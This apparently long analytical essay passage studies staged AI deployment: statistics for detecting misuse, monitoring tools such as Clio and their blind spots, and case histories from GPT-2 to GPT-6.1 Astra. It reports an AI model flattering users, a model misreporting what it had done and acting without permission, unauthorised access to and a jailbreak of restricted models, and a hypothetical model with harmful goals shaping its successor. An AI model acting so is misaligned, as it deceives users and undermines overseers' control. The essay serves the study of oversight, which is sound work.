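- If the developer draws names by lottery, each forger has a 10 per cent chance of getting in and a 3 per cent chance of getting in and being caught. The chance that staff catch at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 per cent.
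- If the developer also vets applicants and turns away 19 forgers in every 20, each one has only a 0.15 per cent chance of getting in and being caught. The chance of catching at least one falls to 3 per cent.

Suppose the developer initially gave a 10 per cent probability that these 20 forgers exist, and the stage passes without incident. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to 5.7 per cent after a lottery stage but only to 9.7 per cent after a vetted stage. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about forgery from the vetted stage, even though the report would be "three months with no incidents" in both cases.

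A vetted stage is still useful for other questions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users could finish their normal work. Trusted partners are good at answering the second question because they are legitimate users and will complain when a filter blocks them. They can answer the first only if some of them try to break the safeguards, and OpenAI continued to pay for expert attacks during the preview. TechSpot (2026) reported that US officials hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before malicious actors had access. Such a stage is mostly a longer search by experts and has the same strengths and blind spots as any other search.

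The developer can make early users more representative without opening the system to everyone. After the vetted stage, it could admit a few hundred people by lottery without vetting, allow each of them five letters a day, and have staff read far more of their sessions than usual. It could also pay people with experience of fraud to spend a month using the system to try to reach a target, such as getting a pharmacy to accept a letter in an agreed test. The low volume of letters limits the damage, but it won't stop a method from spreading if one person can teach it to everyone else.

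Letting in possible forgers on purpose raises an ethical objection. The pharmacists and employers who receive the forged letters never agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither did the patients whose genuine letters people may now distrust. Medical researchers normally need consent before exposing anyone to such a risk. Solaiman argues that the people most affected by AI systems should have the power to shape them or to opt out of dealing with AI entirely, but someone who receives a forged letter has no way to opt out.

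A developer might reply that full release would expose more people to the same harm with fewer staff watching, and that withholding the system also harms people, such as patients whose doctors had no summary. Both points are fair, but they only compare the options and don't provide the missing consent. The reply is weakest when the harm is serious and permanent. For the summariser, the developer could partly meet the objection by telling pharmacies and employers' groups about the stage, giving them a number to call, paying for losses and letting them help decide what would end the stage. These steps would also improve detection, because pharmacists see forged letters that the developer's staff can't recognise.

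### What silence is worth

If staff notice each harmful use with probability *d*, independently of the others, they miss all of *n* harmful uses with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. With *d* = 0.3 and five harmful uses, they miss all five 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5) and notice at least one 83 per cent of the time, so the *r* of 0.8 in the two-period example would require about five harmful uses in the first stage.

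The rule of three can be adapted to silence. When staff notice nothing, the average number of harmful uses they would notice in such a stage could still be as high as 3. Dividing by *d* gives the average number that could be occurring:

| Detection probability *d* | Chance that five harmful uses all go unnoticed | Average number of harmful uses that a silent stage still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | up to 30 |
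| 0.3 | 17% | up to 10 |
| 0.6 | 1% | up to 5 |
| 1 | 0% | up to 3 |

If the stage had 20,000 uses and *d* is 0.3, an average of 10 harmful uses is a rate of one in 2,000. At that rate, the next million uses would include 500 harmful ones, even though nobody saw any during the stage.

It is optimistic to assume that staff catch or miss each letter independently. If the same forger wrote all five letters with the same wording, staff would probably catch all of them or none, and the chance of missing all five would be closer to 70 per cent than 17.

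A detection probability of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports how often Anthropic's automatic safety filters flagged conversations in groups that looked worrying. The filters flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31 per cent in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic has changed its filters since then, and some conversations in these groups may have been acceptable. But the objectionable content was at least visible in the text, as it would not be in a forged letter.

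Staff can estimate *d* by planting cases. Suppose an outside team that hasn't seen the filter slips 50 forgery sessions into the logs over two months, and the staff on watch catch 15. The estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 18 to 45 per cent. This figure covers only the kinds of forgery the outside team thought of, and staff will usually catch a smaller share of uses that nobody has described to them. Reports from outside provide a second estimate. If pharmacies report 10 forgeries made with the summariser and staff had noticed only 2 of them, *d* is probably nearer 20 per cent. That estimate may also be too high, because pharmacists mostly catch the clumsy forgeries, which staff are more likely to spot too.

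### Kinds of use that have not appeared yet

Staff can also use the logs to estimate what share of further uses will be of kinds they haven't yet seen. Suppose they sort the 20,000 uses of the first stage by kind, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of that share is 40/20,000, or 0.2 per cent, which is about 2,000 of the next million uses.

This works because a use picked at random from the log can be treated as if it had arrived last. It would have been new to the staff only if no other use in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the 20,000 uses. The 2,000 are individual uses, so they could be 2,000 different kinds of new use or one kind that 2,000 people discovered.

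The usual margin of error depends on how many kinds appear once and how many appear twice. If 20 kinds appear twice, the share is between about 0.11 and 0.29 per cent, or 1,100 to 2,900 uses in the million. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds. For 20,000 uses and 95 per cent confidence, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 3.6 percentage points of the true share. The true number could then be as high as 38,000 in the million, though this would take an unusual mixture.

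Predicting the number of new kinds is harder. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell a story from the early 1940s about the naturalist Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, in a form that Good and Toulmin later improved, comes from adding and subtracting these counts in turn:

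118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

The formula works well when the new sample is no larger than the old one. For larger samples, its terms grow and its estimates become erratic. Orlitsky and colleagues found better formulas and proved that no method can reliably predict for a new sample whose size, as a multiple of the old one, is much more than the logarithm of the old sample's size. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 10, so after 20,000 uses a developer might hope to predict the number of new kinds in the next 100,000 uses, or perhaps 200,000. A million uses would be 50 times the first stage, which is well out of range. This is a reason to widen access by a factor of two or five at a time and then count again.

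All these figures still depend on how finely staff sort the uses. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied Good–Turing reasoning to data from movement sensors worn by people doing 14 activities. Dividing the activities further by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement produced 78 kinds, and more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. They also suggest counting kinds that have appeared fewer than, say, five times, since one example is hardly enough to test a system. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, about 95 per cent of cases belonged to such thinly covered kinds. A sample that small would leave most diagnoses thinly covered in any hospital, so the figure is a poor guide to larger sets. The stricter count is still a good habit, because staff who have seen a use only twice know little about it beyond the fact that it exists.

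The most important assumption is that further uses come from the same population as the logged ones. Widening access breaks it. Suppose the 20,000 uses came from hospital staff, and the developer then admits the public, who account for 80 per cent of the next million uses. If 5 per cent of the public's uses are of kinds that hospital staff never produced, the share of new kinds is

0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.04%,

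or about 40,000 uses instead of 2,000. Nothing in the hospital's logs could have warned the developer, because the estimate was correct for hospital staff.

People who change their behaviour as they learn cause a similar problem. *STADS* (2018) applies these methods to software testing programs that choose new inputs based on what earlier ones found. The bias was large at the start of a test and shrank as discoveries slowed down. Forgers also adapt, but nobody can expect their discoveries to slow down on schedule. *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization* (2011), a paper on counting microbes, suggests that its method could predict whether a terrorist group will use a new tactic in its next attack. The method assumes that each attack is like drawing a ball from an urn whose contents stay the same, which seems a poor description of people who pick a tactic because nobody expects it.

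### Finding uses that nobody searched for

Sorting 20,000 uses by hand is tedious but possible, while sorting several million is not. In 2024 Anthropic built a system called Clio that has an AI model do it. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a few questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and gathers nearby ones into groups.
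3. Claude reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. Claude arranges the groups, of which there can be thousands, under broader headings that analysts can browse.

Unlike a filter, Clio doesn't require analysts to decide in advance what they are looking for. It is also cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it identified the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because people change topics and seldom state their purpose.

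Clio was best at finding misuse that is visible only across many accounts. In one case it grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that staff also used the tool after the launch of a feature that let Claude operate a computer, to look for harms they might have missed in testing. The same approach could expose a website selling sick notes through 200 summariser accounts, because the requests would resemble one another more than real clinic letters do.

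It would be much less likely to expose one careful forger. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, can't settle what a user intends, and can never prove that a pattern is absent. To protect privacy, it normally discards small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that minimum would remove any use rarer than one in 5,000. It would also remove every kind of use that appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate needs a count of those. Anthropic drops the size limit for safety investigations and lets a small number of staff trace results to accounts. But the grouping method assigns every conversation to a group, so a single forged letter would probably still end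 up among ordinary conversations.

The system also does not cover all conversations. Anthropic's published analyses leave out business customers, and its safety runs cover only part of the traffic from people who build products on its models. If the summariser's developer had built it on another company's model, the developer could not assume that company was watching for forgeries.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, when it published the results of a trial with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations without seeing them. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier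 research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Outsiders may well notice uses that a company's staff would not think to ask about.

The trial also ran into the problem of changing populations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which they could check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on that traffic.

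Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against treating the size of a group of conversations as a measurement. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. About 10 per cent of conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one group. When asked to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for writing summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm, so "legal guidance" can turn into "uncredentialed legal advice". A group is therefore a lead to follow up. For counting, the appendix recommends a classifier with fixed categories.

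### Turning a discovery into a count

Suppose a group of odd summaries leads staff to discover that people are using the system to forge sick notes, a use nobody had listed. Staff can now start counting these cases. They first read some of the sessions and write a definition that two people would apply in the same way. Then they label a random sample by hand, build a classifier that gives a yes or no for each session, and measure its false positives and false negatives.

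They need both kinds of mistake to correct the count. Suppose the classifier catches 80 per cent of forged notes and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of other sessions. It flags 100 of the 20,000 sessions, or 0.5 per cent. The share of forgeries is then

(0.5% − 0.3%) / (80% − 0.3%) = 0.25%,

or 50 sessions. About 40 of the 100 flagged sessions are real forgeries and 60 are false alarms, while the classifier misses another 10 forgeries. Someone who simply reported 100 would have doubled the true figure.

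Staff now have a rate for forged sick notes, with a definition, a date and a reference class. They can track it from week to week. They can also add the forgers' methods to the tests that each new version has to pass, as OpenAI does with newly discovered jailbreaks.

Error rates counted at one stage apply only to that stage. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) builds detectors for chatbot replies that might harm users psychologically, and warns against assuming that a detector's probabilities will remain accurate on real traffic. Suppose the developer admits medical schools, which write teaching letters about invented patients, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The same formula with the old figures would put forgery at 0.38 per cent, an apparent rise of half, when the true rate hadn't changed.

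Staff therefore need to recheck earlier findings at each wider stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that broader adoption brings more access points, more frequent use and a wider range of people affected. After each step, staff should label a fresh sample, plant new test cases and calculate the Good–Turing figure from the new users' logs alone. If they pool the new logs with the old, 20,000 familiar uses by hospital staff can hide 500 unfamiliar ones by newcomers.

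### Rules for widening, holding and stopping

By the end of a stage, the developer has customers waiting and has spent money on the launch, so nearly any result can look good enough. It is much easier to agree on what would count as a bad result before anyone has seen one. The summariser's developer might write down these rules before the first stage:

- **Widen** after 20,000 logged uses, at least 5,000 of them by people whom nobody vetted, provided that staff caught at least 60 per cent of planted forgeries.
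- **Hold** if those conditions are not met, or if staff find a harmful use that was not on the list, until they have estimated how common it is.
- **Withdraw** if staff confirm three or more forgeries in a month, or a single case of serious injury.

Under these rules, if no one reports forgery, the developer can widen access only after showing that forgers had a chance to get in and that staff would probably have noticed them.

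The number of forgeries that triggers withdrawal should depend on the detection probability. Suppose the developer could tolerate an average of 2 forgeries a month but not 10. If *d* is 0.6, staff will notice an average of 1.2 in the tolerable case and 6 in the intolerable one. If the developer withdraws the system when staff notice three in a month, it would withdraw a tolerable system in about 12 per cent of months and miss an intolerable one in about 6 per cent. If *d* is only 0.3, withdrawing at two gives the same 12 per cent of false alarms but misses the intolerable case 20 per cent of the time, so better detection can reduce misses without increasing false alarms.

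Rules of this kind cover only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 that an upcoming model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. But when the company previewed GPT-5.6, it conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. The second rule above therefore requires staff to hold when they find any harmful use that was not on the list. A named person outside the sales team should have the authority to apply this rule, since a rule that needs the launch manager's agreement gives little protection.

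Holding back a release also has drawbacks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that for the most advanced AI companies, it may increase the gravest risks. These companies use their newest models internally to help develop the next ones. A model that had harmful goals, or served only a small group of people, could shape its successor before the public saw either, and delaying release does not prevent this. Delay also widens the gap between the systems inside the company and those that everyone else can study, so society has less time to react and power becomes more concentrated. According to the essay, giving access only to selected partners probably misses most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay public deployment unless they also slow down development and internal use.

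The essay acknowledges reasons to delay public release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and public release lets rival developers use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the essay considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Holding a model back gives real protection if the worst harm would begin with outsiders, such as people seeking help with a biological weapon. If it would begin inside the company, staging only the external release does not address it, and the developer should stage internal use as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate steps with their own safeguards.

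None of this applies to the hospital summariser, because nobody uses it to build better AI. Its developer can still take from the essay that a stage should end when people stop learning from it. If a vetted stage has only a 3 per cent chance of exposing forgers, running it for another month will hardly help, and the developer should either change who is admitted or move to the next stage.

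## What staged deployments have revealed so far

AI companies have released language models in stages since 2019, and their accounts of these releases are the closest thing to a track record for staged deployment. However, the companies had different reasons for staging their releases, and one case that people sometimes cite was not a staged deployment.

### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not appear

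When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. That month it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Solaiman and colleagues recount that versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download each version once it was released.

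Four outside research groups studied the risks in the meantime. The Cornell University group examined how easily machine-written text deceives people and reported diminishing returns from larger models. This suggested that the largest version would be only somewhat more dangerous than the versions people already had.

Very little misuse appeared. Solaiman and colleagues attributed most of the discussion of misuse on public forums to press coverage of the announcement, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. The people taking part seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI cited the lack of visible misuse as one of its reasons for publishing the two largest versions.

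The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because OpenAI had few ways of noticing it. OpenAI had no logs of what people did with the model after downloading it, so it depended on them to discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues warned that the most skilled of their three tiers of actors are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

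There may also have been little misuse to notice. The model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently, and a spammer gains little from a tool that needs constant correction. This is probably the better explanation for ordinary spammers.

Staging probably made little difference to misuse. Before OpenAI published the largest version, students at two universities had built their own copies of GPT-2, and one group had published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would not stop motivated people. But the delay gave researchers some time. In May OpenAI released text generated by all four versions, so that others could train software to recognise machine-written text before the largest version was out.

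Solaiman and colleagues also predicted that a future service would pose a substantial threat by letting unskilled people produce text in bulk through a simple interface, but they could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI opened an interface to a much stronger model, GPT-3, in June 2020.

### GPT-3 and the spam nobody had prepared for

This time OpenAI kept the model on its own computers. It began with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much text they could produce. Soon after dropping the waiting list, it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes what went wrong.

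OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations. It had written its rules and built its detection tools around misleading political content and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. Its staff later stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common.

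The most informative finding is that capping the length of GPT-3's outputs had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had set the cap because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later tested longer outputs in a pilot with a small number of customers, and came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Without the pilot, OpenAI could have kept a limit that hindered honest writers and protected hardly anyone.

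Like most studies of early users, the pilot had an unrepresentative group of participants. Customers who agree to join a developer's study are unlikely to be propagandists, so the finding that the cap made little difference applies mostly to cooperative customers. The pilot is still better evidence than most of what companies have published, because OpenAI changed one limit and checked whether violations rose or fell.

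Staged deployment helped more clearly here than it did with GPT-2. Providing access through OpenAI's own computers let staff discover the medical spam and close the accounts. More benchmark testing before release would probably not have revealed the spam, because OpenAI found that existing academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Staff responded more slowly when the company had no clear policy on a use, as can happen with uses it did not anticipate.

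The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing what share of actors staff detected. If they stopped 300 and had a 30% chance of detecting each one, they missed about 700 others. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described bad decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release, completing it on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later,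 after users had complained in public.

More users in the limited test would not have helped, because people often like flattery, so it registers as an improvement in a test of what they like. If 53 per cent of users prefer the flattering version, a test with 1,000 users gives a 95 per cent interval of about 50 to 56 per cent. A test with 100,000 users narrows the interval to between 52.7 and 53.3 per cent, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

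The expert testers had noticed something that worried them, but they had no measurements to weigh against those that favoured release. A rule like the summariser's, which has staff hold the release if they find a harm that was not on the list, would have given their concern some influence on the decision.

Within days of the full release, OpenAI learned what its limited test had missed. This fits Gans's model, in which wide use can be the quickest way to learn, provided the developer can withdraw the system. OpenAI could withdraw it, and a few days of flattery did most people no lasting damage, though it may have done so to someone in a mental health crisis. The case is a poor guide to harms that are permanent or whose victims don't know which system was involved. For example, employers who receive forged letters won't complain to the developer of the summariser that produced them if they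 have never heard of it.

### Claude Mythos and its two versions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared that attackers would use the model to break into software. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the measurements behind this fear. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times. Anthropic could not count how many people would use the model that way.

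Selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, received access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because defenders needed time and the company needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This is a reasonable way to learn how often the safeguards block honest users, because those users will send much the same requests to both models.

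Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly in the two weeks since (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, but the only source for that claim is one unnamed person.

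So the list of approved organisations did not cover every user, and the people it missed were willing to get round the rules, which is the kind of user a vetted stage is meant to exclude. The incident is weak evidence of how many others got in, because a group that demonstrates its access to a journalist is easy to find, while one planning an attack would have kept quiet.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for everyone, alongside a restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas. Anthropic lifts these limits for people it has vetted and has no plan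 to end the difference on a set date.

Anthropic publishes one comparison that suggests how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3, a small gap. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The comparison doesn't measure how often the safeguards stop an attacker.

It is harder to tell whether the restricted stage made the difference, because Anthropic changed both the product and the number of users between the two stages. Even a trouble-free launch of Fable would not have proved that Anthropic could have safely released Mythos Preview in April. The launch also ran into trouble, and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring it. These are probably the two models that SmarterX says the company took offline under government pressure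 after a reported jailbreak. If so, nine weeks with vetted partners did not prevent the problem, which came to light after the public release.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

Two later stages were much shorter. OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and the US government had to clear customers before they got access (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 26 June 2026). The government was again concerned about cybersecurity. OpenAI set the wider release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

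Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders. The company considered a phased release necessary for safety and was still adjusting its guardrails using feedback from early testers, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Access in the Gemini app required a paid subscription, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026).

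Both stages lasted 13 days, which is long enough to reveal some problems but far too short for others. If 200 approved customers each make 1,000 requests a day, they make 2.6 million requests in 13 days. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 should therefore appear about 26 times, but a misuse that no approved customer would attempt won't appear.

In Argon's first stage, Google gave the defenders a version without the cyber guardrails, so their work could not show whether the guardrails on the public version would hold. That evidence had to come from Google's internal and external red teams and other early testers. Developers should be careful about which lessons they carry over when early users get a different product from the one sold later.

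The security company Wiz, one of the defenders, used Argon to find a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. Earlier models had missed it. Zorz notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it.

We can't tell from the dates for GPT-5.6 and Argon whether anything that happened during the stage affected the decision to widen access. A company could have released after 13 days whether it had learned a great deal or nothing. It would help if each developer had published its conditions for widening access beforehand, just as the summariser's developer wrote down its rules.

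### The release that OpenAI halted in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is easy to confuse with how the company handled the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had decided that the model reached that threshold. It still planned a broad release, but with the strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security, and would prevent some defenders from doing legitimate work.

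In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that internal tests had found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The tests also found it more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

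News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had done. Beaumont's report for the Associated Press called it a delay, the Journal said OpenAI was scrapping the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model. The Journal's description has been the most accurate so far, because OpenAI moved on to another version and published that version's system card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

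The case is poor evidence for staged deployment, since OpenAI stopped the launch it had planned for October before any public stage began. The faults were also in the model's own behaviour, which testers can count in much the same way as errors. The value of staging depends on developers stopping when the evidence is bad, and the case does support the assumption that they will. However, one decision does not show how often a company would do the same, particularly at a later stage when paying customers are already using the system.

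Outside experts welcomed the halt but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that AI agents can behave differently in groups, so tests of a single agent may miss a danger. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

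Internal use can supplement such tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a different model exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

### Stages that give defenders time

Some of these stages were meant mainly to let governments, hospitals and telephone companies repair their systems before attackers got an equally powerful tool, rather than to show how people would use the machine learning system. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes early access for defenders as an "adaptation window", and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* refers to a head start against cyber threats.

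Vetting users makes a stage a poor way to learn about misuse. But when the stage is meant to give defenders a head start, the developer needs to vet users so that only defenders get access.

| Release | Main purpose of the first stage | Could the first users reveal misuse by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learning, and time for society to adapt | Only if they talked about it in public |
| GPT-3 | Learning | Partly, since customers applied from outside and OpenAI could monitor use |
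| GPT-4o update | Learning whether users liked it | No, because nobody was measuring harm |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Time for defenders and for building safeguards | Hardly, apart from the people who got in uninvited |
| GPT-5.6 | Limiting cyber risk while testing safeguards | Hardly, because the government cleared the customers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Time for defenders | Hardly, and the defenders had a different version |

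A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. It said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws Mythos found had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger and counted 202 fixed findings across 113 software projects. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made VulnCheck's reviewer doubt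 Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were genuine.

Outsiders can check the 202 but not the ten thousand. Dividing one by the other would still be unfair, because the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has disclosed, and the company says human checking limits how many it can disclose. The ledger may also omit partners who repaired their own products.

A hypothetical example shows why the rate of repair matters. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws and can patch 500 a month. A two-month head start lets them patch 1,000, or 10 per cent. Those patches may prevent most of the damage if defenders can tell which flaws attackers would find first, but otherwise attackers still have 9,000 flaws to choose from. Inviting another hundred organisations to search would uncover more flaws but wouldn't speed up repairs unless they also brought people who can write patches.

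The length of defenders' head start also depends on rival companies. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI was offering a version with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders. Restricting Mythos therefore gave defenders about a month before another company had a similar model, and any protection after that depended partly on OpenAI's decisions.

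On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. Staged deployments by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI cannot cover people who download another developer's weights. Resold access is a problem for hosted systems too, because the buyer is never on the developer's customer list.

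The Centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is consistent with the restrictions having kept the most advanced methods away from attackers, but also with attackers never having needed those methods.

A developer deciding how to release a system should count only the harm it would add to what people can already do with open models. In the two-period example, a serious unplanned use caused harm of 1,000 a period. Suppose open models already make four fifths of that harm possible, so the system would add only 200. Full release is then worth 200 − 400*p*, and staging with *r* = 0.8 is worth 110 − 140*p*. Staging is best only when *p* is between about 35 and 79 per cent, instead of between 5.6 and 29 per cent. Below about 35 per cent,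 the developer should release fully.

This argument is correct as far as it goes, but it is also convenient for developers. If every developer skips the first stage because someone else's system is already out, no new system will go through one. A developer who relies on this argument should test the open model on the same harmful task and record how much its results differ from those of the developer's own model.

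### How far to trust this record

Nearly all of these accounts come from the companies that ran the deployments, which sell the systems and chose what to measure and publish. Outsiders supplied several of the less favourable facts. Journalists reported the unauthorised access to Mythos, a security company counted the repaired flaws, and users complained about GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI has admitted that it prepared for the wrong misuse of GPT-3 and that it released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts. These admissions deserve more weight than an announcement that a phased approach is responsible, because they are embarrassing and OpenAI had little to gain from making them.

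Successes are also easier to publish than failures, which can distort the record. Suppose developers run 20 stages, 8 of which have a serious problem. Staff find the problem in 4 of those stages and miss it in the other 4, so the true success rate is 50 per cent. If developers publish 3 of the 4 successes and the public hears about only 1 of the 4 failures, readers see a success rate of 75 per cent. If developers also describe 6 of the 12 stages without a serious problem as successful because no incidents occurred, readers see 9 successes in 10 stages.

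The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has observed the same release without stages. GPT-2 might have caused equally little trouble if OpenAI had published all four versions in February 2019. If OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to everyone at once, the same medical spam might have appeared on the first day, and staff might have stopped it sooner because they had more examples, or they might have been overwhelmed. Comparing staged releases with unstaged ones doesn't answer this, because companies tend to stage the models they fear most. If the staged releases had more incidents, that might only be because companies had correctly judged which models were riskier.

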